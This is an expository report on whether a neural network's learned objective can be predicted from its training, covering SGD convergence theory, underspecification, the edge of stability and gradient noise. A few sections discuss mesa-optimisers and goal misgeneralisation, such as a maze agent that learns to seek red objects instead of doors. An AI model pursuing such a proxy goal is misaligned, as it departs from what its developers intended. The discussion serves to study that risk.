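# Predicting what objective a trained neural network will pursue from how it is trained

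## From a training loss to a learned objective

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable coefficients, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a text, combines them layer by layer using the weights, and outputs numbers that represent a label, the next word or a move in a game. Developers choose the network's layout, called its architecture, and collect data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. The resulting system has passed a known test, but its developers often know rather little about what it will do in other situations. Researchers in machine-learning theory and AI safety study whether developers could know more, and in particular whether they could predict what the finished system will aim at.

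### Weights, loss and the gradient step

The loss is a score that measures error on the training data, so lower is better. For prediction tasks, a common choice is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, averaged over the examples. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and collects reward for the results. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) fits this case into the same scheme by using the negative of the expected reward as the loss.

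The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone grew a little. Moving each weight a small distance against its slope lowers the loss. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step is expensive, so the standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates it from a random sample. With x(n) for the whole list of weights after n steps, the update is

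x(n+1) = x(n) − η·g(n)

where g(n) is the gradient on the sample and η, the step size or learning rate, sets how far the weights move. If η is too large the weights can fly apart, and if it is too small they barely move. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, splits g(n) into the gradient on all the training data and a remainder that averages to zero at every step, whatever has happened before. That remainder is the gradient noise.

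A training run therefore has two sources of randomness, the initial weights and the order of the data. A single number, the seed, determines both. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds start with different weights and update them differently.

How much the route matters depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes beneath the surface. Every stationary point, meaning a point where the gradient is zero, is then a lowest point. Networks with several layers generally don't have convex losses. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct output is the input itself. The squared error is proportional to (ab − 1)², which is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1. Halfway between these points, at a = b = 0, the gradient is also zero but the error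 is not. This point is a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Weissmann warns that on non-convex surfaces one can in general hope only that gradient descent reaches some stationary point.

### A model with two weights

Problems can arise even without non-convexity, as an even simpler model shows. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2, where w1 and w2 are the weights. (From here on, an x without a step number is an input.) Every training input has the form (x, 2x), and the correct answer is x. On such an input the model outputs (w1 + 2·w2)·x, so the error is zero exactly when w1 + 2·w2 = 1.

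That equation describes a line, and every pair of weights on the line has zero loss. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, the model copies the first number. With w1 = 0 and w2 = ½, it ignores the first number and halves the second. With w1 = 3 and w2 = −1, it triples the first number and subtracts the second. On the input (1, 0), where the second number is not double the first, the output is w1. Training does not constrain this output, which is 1 for the first model, 0 for the second and 3 for the third, and can be any number for other pairs on the line. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would the usual check on held-out examples, because those come from the same source and their second number is also double the first.

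Suppose SGD trains a model on two examples, x = 1 and x = 3. The loss is half the squared error, both weights start at zero and the learning rate η is 0.02. The average gradient over both examples is (−5, −10), which would move the weights to (0.1, 0.2). SGD instead draws one example at random. If it draws x = 1, the gradient is (−1, −2) and the weights move to (0.02, 0.04). If it draws x = 3, the gradient is (−9, −18) and the weights move to (0.18, 0.36). The noise is the drawn example's gradient minus the average gradient, which is (4, 8) in the first case and (−4, −8) in the second, or zero on average. Repeated steps bring the weights to the line where the loss is zero, and where they reach it depends on where they started.

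The loss in this model is convex, and it is lowest at exactly the points on the line. So we can be guaranteed that training will reach the lowest possible loss and still know nothing about the output for (1, 0).

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the same comparison with a system of equations that has more unknowns than equations. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from a second kind of failure, in which the training data conflict with what the developers want. The second kind is easier to forecast. If someone had recorded the targets as 1.1·x where the developers wanted x, every zero-loss pair would make the same mistake, and anyone could foresee it by inspecting the data. The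 output for (1, 0) is harder to foresee because it can differ between two runs that both reach zero loss, and it can't be worked out from the data alone.

### Four things to predict

"Predicting the outcome of training" can mean predicting the final loss, the final weights, the function the network computes on all inputs, or the objective that explains this function. A method can predict some of these correctly and others incorrectly.

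The loss is the easiest target to predict. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares current practice to industrial chemistry, because developers adjust the data, architecture and optimiser to reach a chosen loss. They use scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating loss to model size, data and computation. Chemists know what their product will do, but the paper argues that AI developers do not know a system's properties in advance, partly because many low-loss solutions solve the problem in different ways. In the two-weight model, the forecast "the loss will reach zero" is correct but does not help predict what the model will do on (1, 0).

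Predicting a trained network's weights would be enough mathematically, because the weights and architecture together determine the output for every input. But researchers can't easily read the behaviour of a network with billions of weights from the weights themselves, as they could with two. They mostly have to try inputs, and they can't try them all.

Requiring a forecast to give the exact weights is also needlessly strict, because different weights can produce the same function. A forecaster could get every individual weight wrong and still correctly predict everything the network does. In the network with weights a and b, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such symmetries. In the simplest, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't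 change what the network computes. A layer of ten interchangeable units has 3,628,800 such arrangements.

The function on all inputs is closer to what developers and users care about, but it is difficult to predict on inputs that training did not contain. Behaviour on new kinds of input is called out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the training objective by definition does not determine this behaviour, since it measures error only on familiar kinds of data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector whose training and test photographs all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass and so miss a cow on sand. For this reason, they count the data as part of the training objective. The classical guarantees of learning theory relate performance on sampled examples to expected performance under the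 same loss and the same source of data. Important failures under a different loss or on data from a different source can persist even if the optimiser worked perfectly and the sample was arbitrarily large.

Knowing the whole function a network computes may not be enough to identify its objective. A network that plans ahead and a gigantic table of stored responses could in principle agree on every input, though only the planner contains anything like a goal. Several goals may also fit the same behavior. But an objective is useful for prediction because it is much shorter than a full description of the function. Someone who knows that a chess program plays to win cannot list its moves, but can say with some confidence how its games against beginners will end. For systems that will meet situations nobody has listed, such a summary may be the only way to predict their behavior.

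### Two readings of "learned objective"

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues first posed the question in its present form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish what training selects a system for from what the system itself optimises, if anything. Their example is a bottle cap, which its designer optimised to keep water in but which does not itself search for ways to do so. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among networks, which this report calls the loss or the reward. Training might find a network that itself runs a search, comparing possible actions or plans by a criterion stored within it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good results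 in training.

An agent can learn a different objective from the one its training reward was meant to teach. In an imagined maze task, an agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent might go to a door or, just as competently, to a red object. "Reach something red" is a proxy goal, meaning one that earns high reward in training but departs from the intended goal elsewhere. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes the resulting failure, goal misgeneralisation, from the more familiar case in which a system becomes incompetent in new surroundings. Blundering into walls, for example, would not be evidence that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

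In one sense, a learned objective is a goal represented inside the network. Whether a network has one depends on its internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues stress that it may not, because training need not produce a network that searches. Their definition requires both an internal search and an explicit criterion. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a looser definition based on internally represented goals, which can also be implicit as long as the learned representations play a similar role.

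On the second reading, a learned objective is a compact description that predicts what the system chooses, whatever its internal mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues also have a term for this, the behavioural objective, and they recognise its weakness. A bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but that description explains nothing because it only repeats the behaviour.

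*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system makes sense when it helps to predict the system. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right at random. The measure compares how well the mouse's moves are predicted by a coin toss and by the hypothesis that it is after the cheese, allowing for any degree of competence. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives to the actual moves, minus the same average for the coin. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes there scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs from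 the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure records how well the cheese accounts for the mouse's moves, whether toward it or away from it.

The readings disagree about what a forecast would describe. If an objective is an internal goal, the network either has it or does not. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett's view as roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system has goals, only descriptions in terms of goals that fit its behaviour better or worse. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, state that no established method exists for attributing goals reliably. They add that behaviour alone can mislead, because a system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, or may behave well in pursuit of a different goal.

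A working definition that stays neutral between the two treats a learned objective as a goal that explains and predicts a trained model's choices, including in situations absent from training. Requiring prediction in new situations rules out the bottle cap's empty objective, which can be written down only after the behaviour is known. It also means that any claim about an internal goal can be tested against what the system goes on to do. The two-weight model has no learned objective in any interesting sense, because it computes a weighted sum and a forecast of its behaviour needs only that function.

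### What a forecast has to name

A useful forecast gives the probability of a specific behaviour in a specific situation, and is made before training or early in the run. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "contract" for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a purpose-built test can prove false. Ordinary held-out testing checks only one contract, which covers average performance on more data from the same source. A contract for the two-weight model might be that its output for (1, 0) will lie between 0 and 0.5. One for the maze agent might be that it will walk to the chair in at least nine out of ten trials when offered a blue door and a red chair. To turn a contract into a forecast, the forecaster adds a probability, such as 70 per cent, and a date.

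That 70 per cent could reflect real variation between training runs or the forecaster's ignorance. If a hundred runs with different seeds produced seventy chair-seekers and thirty door-seekers, only information about the particular run could improve the forecast. If all hundred did the same thing, a better theory could remove the uncertainty.

The date of a forecast matters because, once training is over, anyone can put the agent in front of the chair and watch what it does. A forecast is more useful than that test while the developers can still change the data or the reward, or when they cannot safely stage the situation. "It will have good values" fails as a forecast at any date because it doesn't specify a situation in which someone could find it wrong.

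## What convergence theorems for stochastic gradient descent guarantee

A convergence theorem makes assumptions about the loss, the gradient noise and the step sizes, and shows that some quantity approaches a limit as training continues. Convergence of the weights is more useful to a forecaster than convergence of the loss alone, because the weights determine the network's output for every input. For losses like those of neural networks, the standard theorem shows only that the gradient becomes small, which is a weaker result than convergence of the weights or the loss.

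### Shrinking steps and convex losses

The idea behind SGD goes back to a 1951 paper by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro. They wanted to find the setting at which a quantity reaches a target value, when every measurement of it contains random error. *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms (Including Stochastic Gradient Descent)* (2007), a notebook page, contrasts their method with a naive one that averages many measurements at each setting. Robbins and Monro instead adjusted the setting a little after every measurement, in proportion to how far the measurement missed the target. This procedure is SGD when the quantity is the gradient and the target is zero.

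If the step size stays the same throughout, the setting generally never comes to rest, because the error in each new measurement moves it again. The steps therefore have to shrink, though not too quickly. With η(n) for the step size at step n, the Robbins–Monro conditions are

η(1) + η(2) + η(3) + … = ∞

η(1)² + η(2)² + η(3)² + … < ∞

The first condition lets the weights travel any distance. The second limits the noise. Random errors from successive steps partly cancel, and the variance of their sum grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. If that sum is finite, the late steps together add almost no random movement. Steps of 0.1/n satisfy both conditions, but steps of 0.1/n² shrink too fast. They add up to only about 0.16, so a run whose sampled gradients have length at most 1 can't get further than that from its starting point. The weights still converge in such a run, but Dereich and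 Kassing (2024) point out in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes for Łojasiewicz-Landscapes* that the limit need not be a stationary point.

On a convex loss, SGD with suitable step sizes reaches the minimum loss. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives a version of this result for step sizes proportional to 1/√n. It assumes that the gradients and the distance to the minimum stay within fixed limits. The average loss over the first K steps then exceeds the minimum loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. A forecaster who knows the minimum loss can use this result to predict the training loss for any random seed.

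Predicting the weights requires a stronger assumption. A loss is strictly convex if a straight line between any two points on its surface lies above the surface between them. Such a loss can't have two lowest points, because the point halfway between them would be lower. Strong convexity requires the curvature to be at least some positive number c in every direction, which guarantees that exactly one lowest point exists. If the nth step size is proportional to 1/n and the steps are large enough at the start, the expected excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the weights approach that lowest point from any start. With a constant step size, the bound on the excess loss levels off at ηLσ²/(2c), where η is the step size, L the largest curvature and σ² the variance of the gradient noise. Halving the step size halves this remainder but roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach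 it. Developers often apply the same reasoning informally by lowering the step size when the loss stops falling.

The model with two weights from the previous section is convex but not strictly convex, so it has a whole line of solutions. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of 0.05·(w1² + w2²) to its loss. The sum is strongly convex, and its only minimum is at about w1 = 0.199 and w2 = 0.398. Every seed now leads to the same weights, so we can predict before training that the output for the input (1, 0) will be 0.199. We would like to make such forecasts for neural networks, but this one is possible only because the developer chose a penalty that selects among solutions that fit the data about equally well. A penalty on the distance from (3, −1) would also give a unique solution, but the output for (1, 0) would then be 3.

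### A bound for non-convex losses

For non-convex losses, theorists measure convergence by the length of the gradient instead of the distance to the minimum. The standard bound assumes that the loss never falls below some value f*, that the loss is smooth with constant L, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the gradient noise has mean zero and variance at most σ².

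Let f(n) be the loss after n steps and G(n) the gradient on all the training data at that point, with g(n) as before for the gradient on the sample. Smoothness limits how far the loss can rise above its straight-line continuation, so a step of −η·g(n) gives

f(n+1) ≤ f(n) − η·G(n)·g(n) + (L/2)·η²·|g(n)|²

Now average over the random sample. The gradient g(n) averages to G(n), and its squared length averages to at most |G(n)|² + σ². If η is at most 1/L, the factor (L/2)·η² in front of |G(n)|² is at most η/2, which leaves

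average of f(n+1) ≤ f(n) − (η/2)·|G(n)|² + (L/2)·η²·σ²

The middle term is the progress that the step makes and the last term is the damage that noise can do. Adding up this inequality over N steps cancels all the intermediate losses. Since the total fall can't exceed f(0) − f*, rearranging gives

average of |G(n)|² over N steps ≤ 2·(f(0) − f*)/(η·N) + L·η·σ²

A larger step shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With a starting gap f(0) − f* of 2, L = 10, σ² = 1 and one million steps, the best constant step is about 0.0006 and the bound is about 0.013, which corresponds to a typical gradient length of about 0.11. One million steps is realistic, since *Tight Long-Term Tail Decay of (Clipped) SGD in Non-Convex Optimization* (Armacki, Bajović and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the length of the training run for the original BERT, a well-known language model. Even if the step is retuned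 for each N, the bound falls only in proportion to 1/√N, so making it ten times smaller would take 100 million steps.

What this implies about the loss depends on the curvature. If the weights lie in a bowl whose curvature is at least c in every direction, the excess loss is at most the squared gradient length divided by 2c. This bound is about 0.0006 when c = 10, but about 0.6, nearly a third of the starting gap, when c = 0.01.

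When the loss surface is not a bowl, the size of the gradient may not indicate how high the loss is. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the gradient on every example is zero at the saddle a = b = 0. A run that starts there never moves, so it learns nothing, yet it satisfies the bound because its average gradient is exactly zero.

Networks that satisfy the same bound can also behave differently on new inputs. In the two-weight model, the gradient is zero everywhere on the line of zero-loss solutions, so the bound does not distinguish between these solutions. The bound depends only on the starting loss, the smoothness, the noise, the step size and the number of steps, so two networks with the same values for these have the same bound, even if one classifies photographs and the other plays chess.

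The bound also applies to an average over the points visited in training, but developers usually keep only one model, typically the last. *Formal guarantees for heuristic optimization algorithms used in machine learning* (2022) notes that a small average implies only that at least one visited point has a gradient that small. With shrinking steps and further smoothness conditions, the expected squared gradient at the last weights goes to zero. The bound also averages over the random samples, so it allows occasional bad runs, which is a serious problem when a developer can train only once. Armacki and colleagues therefore studied the probability that a run of t steps never reaches a gradient below a fixed threshold. For bounded gradients and noise, they showed that in the long run this probability falls roughly like exp(−C·t/log t), where the constant C depends on the problem. Earlier results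 implied only exp(−C·√t). For a million steps, t/log t is about 72,000 and √t is 1,000, so the improvement is large, but the result still concerns only whether the run reaches a small gradient.

### Stronger conclusions from stronger assumptions

A gradient that shrinks to zero doesn't by itself force the weights to settle. They could circle forever around a ring of stationary points, moving ever more slowly but never stopping. Mathematicians know smooth surfaces, one of them nicknamed the Mexican hat, on which even noise-free descent does this. Dereich and Kassing exclude such cases with an inequality named after the Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz. Near every stationary point with loss f₀, it requires

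|G| ≥ C·|f − f₀|^β

for some positive C and some β from ½ up to but not including 1. The surface may flatten out near a stationary point, but the gradient can't become too small while the loss is still different from f₀.

All analytic functions, meaning functions that equal their own power series around every point, satisfy this. A network's loss is analytic if the loss formula and the activation functions (the curves that the network's units apply to their inputs) are analytic and the data lie in a bounded range. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are both analytic. For such networks, Dereich and Kassing proved that SGD converges with probability 1 to a single stationary point on runs whose weights stay bounded. If the noise has roughly constant size and enough finite moments, the result holds for step sizes proportional to n^(−γ) with 2/3 < γ ≤ 1.

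The theorem implies that the weights will settle, so the network's output on any given input will settle too, even if training contained no inputs of that kind. Testing the network after enough training therefore means testing the model that further training would also produce, but the theorem does not specify how much training is enough. Its condition that the weights stay bounded can also fail. When a classifier can label all its training examples correctly, scaling up its weights often keeps lowering the usual logarithmic loss, so there is no minimum at which the weights can settle. Adding a large enough penalty on the size of the weights keeps them bounded.

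The limit could still be a saddle. A saddle is strict if the surface curves downwards from it in at least one direction. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues proved in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) that SGD avoids strict saddles with probability 1 for a wide range of shrinking step sizes. *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2023) extends the result to gradients without a fixed upper limit and to variants with momentum, in which each step also carries over part of the previous one. Roughly, noise pushes the weights slightly off the saddle, and the downward curvature then moves them further away.

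For the network with weights a and b, these theorems are nearly enough to predict what the trained network will compute. Its only stationary points are the saddle at a = b = 0 and the points where ab = 1, and a run that stays bounded converges to one of them. The noise vanishes at the saddle, so it can't push a run away, but the saddle attracts only runs that start on the line a = −b, and random starting weights have probability zero of landing there. So, with suitably small steps, the run ends at ab = 1, and the trained network outputs its input for every input. This prediction is possible because we can list all the stationary points and see that every one except the saddle gives the same function, but nobody has such a list for a network of practical size.

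Adding a third layer can create a saddle that the avoidance theorems don't cover. If the network multiplies its input by a, b and c in turn, the loss surface has no curvature at a = b = c = 0, so the saddle there isn't strict. The theorems also guarantee avoidance only in the limit. Gradient descent can take exponential time to escape saddle points, according to earlier work cited in *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods*. A forecaster can conclude from the theorems that a long enough run won't end at a strict saddle, but can't tell which minimum it will reach or how good that minimum is.

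Theorists have proved that training converges to the lowest possible training loss for very wide networks, which have many more units in each layer than they need to fit the data. Many of these proofs rely on the strongest case of the Łojasiewicz inequality, where β = ½ and f₀ equals the global minimum f*. Under this condition, the gradient is non-zero wherever the loss is above f*, so there are no bad local minima or saddle points. Weissmann treats this condition, along with convexity, as a standard assumption. A typical proof shows that a wide enough network satisfies the condition throughout a region around its random starting weights, and that the weights stay in this region during training. Under a particular scaling of the weights, the trained function has a closed form in the limit of infinite width.

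The forecast here is that the network will fit every training example for practically every seed, but this does not determine its outputs on other inputs. The two-weight model, which satisfies the same condition, is an example. With the step size of 0.02 used earlier, each draw of x = 1 multiplies w1 + 2·w2 − 1 by 0.9, and each draw of x = 3 multiplies it by 0.1. This quantity goes to zero in every run, whatever the starting weights, but the output for (1, 0) still depends on those weights.

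### Do real runs meet the assumptions?

No single smoothness constant L works even for the smallest multi-layer network, which multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. With an input of 1, the curvature of half the squared error in the direction of a is b², which is 1 at b = 1, 100 at b = 10, and has no upper limit. Patel, Zhang and Tian (2022), in *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that no single L works for a chain of four weights with a logistic output, or for a similarly small recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. They also found that the variance of the gradient noise has no upper limit in either network.

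Without these assumptions, they show that SGD with suitably shrinking steps will, with probability 1, either converge to a stationary point or diverge. Under an additional technical condition, the loss converges to a finite value even if the weights diverge. They give no rate of convergence because, for any proposed rate, one can construct a loss, a noise process and a starting point that violate it. A theorem broad enough to cover ordinary networks therefore gives no number comparable to the 0.013 above.

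Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. They followed the usual recipe, training for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, and cutting the step size by a factor of ten every 30 epochs. Within each period of constant step size, the loss levelled off but the gradient length stayed roughly the same. The gradient noise grew during training.

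They checked four mundane explanations for why the gradient did not vanish. To check whether the step was too large, they repeated the run with constant steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the gradient did not vanish in any of them. To check whether training was too short, they extended the run with step 0.01 to 300 epochs. Training made no clear progress after about 50 epochs, and the gradient did not shrink. They also considered measurement error, since a random sample overestimates the gradient's length. Their estimate fell from 2.68 to 0.70 as the sample grew to about 160,000 images, but it levelled off there instead of continuing towards zero. Finally, some networks have kinks in their loss surface that could keep the weights bouncing, so they tested Transformer-XL, a language model that the team treats as differentiable and therefore free of such kinks. It showed the same pattern on WikiText-103,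 a large collection of Wikipedia text.

A gradient can level off above zero without contradicting the bound, because the bound's second term, L·η·σ², doesn't shrink with more steps. The dependence on step size is harder to reconcile with the theory. The bound permits a smaller gradient in the long run when the step is smaller, but Zhang and colleagues found that smaller steps went with larger gradients, more noise and greater sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. So L and σ² change with the step size the developer picks, and a forecaster can't look them up before training as if they were fixed properties of the task.

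The classical picture did hold in one experiment, where a ResNet fitted the training data of CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of images, almost perfectly and its gradient went to zero. The team expected this, because a near-zero logarithmic loss forces the gradient to be small as long as the weights stay bounded. Convergence to a stationary point may therefore be a fair description only of networks that can fit all their training data.

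The average loss can converge while the weights keep moving. In a two-variable example, Zhang and colleagues ran noise-free gradient descent on the function 100·sin θ1·sin θ2, whose smoothness constant is 100. Theory guarantees convergence for step sizes below 2/100 = 0.02. At a step size of 0.01, the run soon reached a minimum and stopped. At 0.04, it ended up cycling among a few points. Near a minimum, where the curvature is 100, a step size of 0.04 multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 0.04·100 = −3, so the run lands on the other side, three times as far away. The cycling never stops, but the loss averaged over many steps converges, and the average gradient length converges to a value above zero.

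To generalise this, the team considered the distribution of all the weights that a run visits. A distribution is an invariant measure of the training procedure if applying one more update to weights drawn from it leaves the distribution unchanged. Zhang and colleagues proved that training with a penalty on the weights approaches such a distribution at least approximately, in the sense that the average change in loss per step tends to zero. The proof requires a step size that isn't too large and starting weights within a certain range, but no smoothness constant. Apart from random fluctuations, the average change over n steps is the difference between the first and last loss, divided by n, so it must tend to zero if the loss stays bounded. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay bounded. The theorem doesn't give the final loss or describe the long-run distribution of SGD, and the long-run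 averages may not have a limit.

If a network's weights keep changing as training continues, the final model depends on when the developer stops. Average performance may barely differ between stopping points even though individual answers change. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers that found fairly stable accuracy but large variation in predictions for individual images. A forecaster could therefore predict a model's accuracy correctly but fail to predict its answer to a particular question.

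### The edge of stability

Noise is only one reason large networks keep moving. On a simple bowl, ½·S·u², where u is the signed distance from the minimum and S is the curvature, the gradient is S·u. Each step of noise-free gradient descent with step size η therefore multiplies u by 1 − η·S. If S is below 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, so u shrinks. Above 2/η, the factor is less than −1, and u changes sign and grows in size with every step. The two-weight model has a sharpness of 25, so full-data gradient descent diverges for any step size above 0.08. At 0.1, the error grows by half at every step and after 20 steps is more than 3,000 times its initial size.

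Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe how training can succeed even after the sharpness crosses 2/η. In a typical run on all the data at once, the sharpness rises steadily, for reasons that theorists can't yet explain, until it passes this threshold. In an image network they trained with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, and the loss went up. But the run did not diverge. The sharpness dropped below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle began again. From then on, the sharpness hovered around 200, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell in the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

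The swings themselves bring the sharpness down. In a valley with a gently sloping floor, the loss is h(v) + ½·S(v)·u², where v is the position along the valley, u is the sideways displacement from the floor, h(v) is the height of the floor and S(v) is the curvature of the walls. The slope along the valley is h′(v) + ½·S′(v)·u². The sideways pushes cancel as u alternates between positive and negative, but u² is positive on both sides, so the second term always pushes towards wider parts of the valley, where the sharpness is lower. This push is stronger when the swings are larger. A bowl with the same curvature everywhere has no wider part, which is why gradient descent on it diverges.

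This undermines the first step in deriving the gradient bound. The bound requires η·L to be at most 1, but at the edge of stability the step size times the sharpness is about 2. A smaller step size helps only temporarily, because the sharpness then tends to rise to the new, higher threshold.

### Can a model of the path forecast the run?

Since the swings are fast and their centre drifts slowly, Cohen and colleagues model only the centre. Their equation, the central flow, follows the slope of the loss as ordinary descent with infinitely small steps would, but never enters regions where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. When there is one unstable direction, the centre moves with velocity

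−(G + ½·V·∇S)

where ∇S is the direction in which sharpness rises fastest and V is the average squared size of the swings. The value of V follows from the requirement that the sharpness stay at the threshold, which gives V = −2·G·∇S/|∇S|². In other words, the swings are just large enough to cancel the increase in sharpness that plain descent would cause. The derivation is informal, but the flow accurately reproduced the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures. It also accounts for the jumpy loss, which is the sum of a steadily falling loss at the centre and an extra amount due to the swings.

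*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) replaces the requirement of constant sharpness with an equation for the swings. In its three coupled equations, the centre moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends of a swing, the direction of the swings turns towards the sharpest direction, and their half-width m changes at the rate (S − 2/η)·m. The swings therefore grow when the sharpness S is above the threshold 2/η and shrink when it is below. Because they take time to grow, the sharpness first overshoots the threshold and then oscillates around it, as it does in real runs. The central flow does not reproduce this behaviour because it holds the sharpness exactly at the threshold.

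Marion tested Edge Flow on four architectures and two loss functions, each with a small subset of CIFAR-10. In one experiment, a convolutional network learned to sort 1,000 images into four classes. Edge Flow and the central flow predicted the training loss well, with almost identical curves, and tracked the general course of the sharpness. Their predicted weights were closer to each other than to the real weights. Edge Flow reproduced the initial oscillations of the sharpness, but their timing was off at the default setting because small numerical errors shift it considerably. It also underestimated how far above the threshold the sharpness settled in the real run.

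Several related models appeared around the same time. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, connect the central flow with their own rod flow, which treats two successive positions as the ends of a moving rod. Both follow from a function of two sets of weights, w and w′:

f(w) + f(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

Its gradient is zero at exactly the pairs (w, w′) where gradient descent takes w to w′ and w′ back to w, including stationary points, where w = w′. Rod flow averages out the fast alternation from step to step, while the central flow also averages out the slower rise and fall in the size of the swings. Regis and Chewi extend both flows to Adam and AdamW, adaptive methods that developers commonly use to train large networks, and report that these versions track real training runs on representative architectures into the edge of stability and beyond.

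None of these models can predict a training run with little computation. Each step of Edge Flow's simulation takes two gradient evaluations and a curvature calculation that needs about as much computation as another gradient evaluation. By default, the simulation makes eight such steps for every step of the real run, so it takes about 24 times as much computation as the run itself. At the coarsest setting, it still takes three times as much. The central flow needs more computation per simulated step because it has to extract the sharpest directions and solve an optimisation problem for the swings. Both simulations start from the same initial weights and use the same data as the run, so anyone able to carry them out could train the network and observe the result instead. No one has proven a limit on how far the simulated path can stray from the real one, and Marion lists this as an open problem.

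The models are better suited to explaining training runs and suggesting changes to them. Edge Flow attributes the spike in the loss at the start of the edge of stability to the delay before the swings grow. If that is right, starting with slightly larger swings should shrink the spike, and it did in simulations based on a three-layer network and 400 images. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the sharpest direction might stabilise large training runs, but he has not tried it at that scale.

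A developer who trains on the full data with a step size of 0.02, and for long enough, can predict beforehand that the sharpness of the final weights will be near 100, without knowing the seed. This doesn't directly predict what the network will do with a new input, since very different functions can have the same sharpness. The prediction is also derived for training without gradient noise. Researchers have observed similar behaviour in SGD, but Cohen and colleagues, and also Marion, leave SGD versions of their flows to future work.

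## What gradient noise does to the outcome

Robbins and Monro's shrinking steps suppress gradient noise, and models of the edge of stability leave it out, but noise could make training easier to forecast. If it moved the weights between valleys in the loss often enough, the starting point would stop mattering, and a forecaster could use the loss and the noise alone to calculate the probability that training ends in each valley. Physicists similarly predict the behavior of a gas without knowing where each molecule started.

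### The long-run density under uniform noise

Take a model with a single weight w, a constant step size η, and Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same variance σ² everywhere. Imagine a large number of runs side by side, and let p(w) be the density of runs at w. In each step, the slope f′(w) carries runs downhill past w in proportion to η·f′(w)·p(w). The random part of the step has variance η²σ², and it spreads runs from crowded places to emptier ones in proportion to ½·η²σ²·p′(w). The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

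½·η²σ²·p′(w) = −η·f′(w)·p(w)

The solution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−2·f(w)/(ησ²))

This is the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, with the step size η acting as temperature. The formula stays the same for any number of weights if the noise is independent between directions and has variance σ² in each. The formula is an approximation for small steps. For the quadratic loss ½·S·w², it gives the weight a variance of ησ²/(2S), while the exact value is ησ²/(S·(2 − ηS)). The two nearly agree when ηS is small, but the exact variance grows without limit as ηS approaches 2, the edge of stability.

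Suppose η = 0.001 and σ² = 1, and two wells have the same shape but differ in depth by 0.01. The density is then e^20, or about 500 million, times higher at the bottom of the deeper well. Given enough time, nearly all runs would be in the deeper well. But a run must cross the barrier between the wells to get from one to the other. If the barrier is 0.05 above the bottom of the well the run is in, crossing it takes on the order of e^100 steps, or about 10^43.

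A well's width matters too. The weights spread over a distance proportional to 1/√S in each direction, so a well with a hundredth of the curvature is ten times as wide. If it were that much flatter in nine directions, it would have a billion times the volume, enough to outweigh the factor of e^20. (Bayesian accounts of complexity build on a similar count of volume.)

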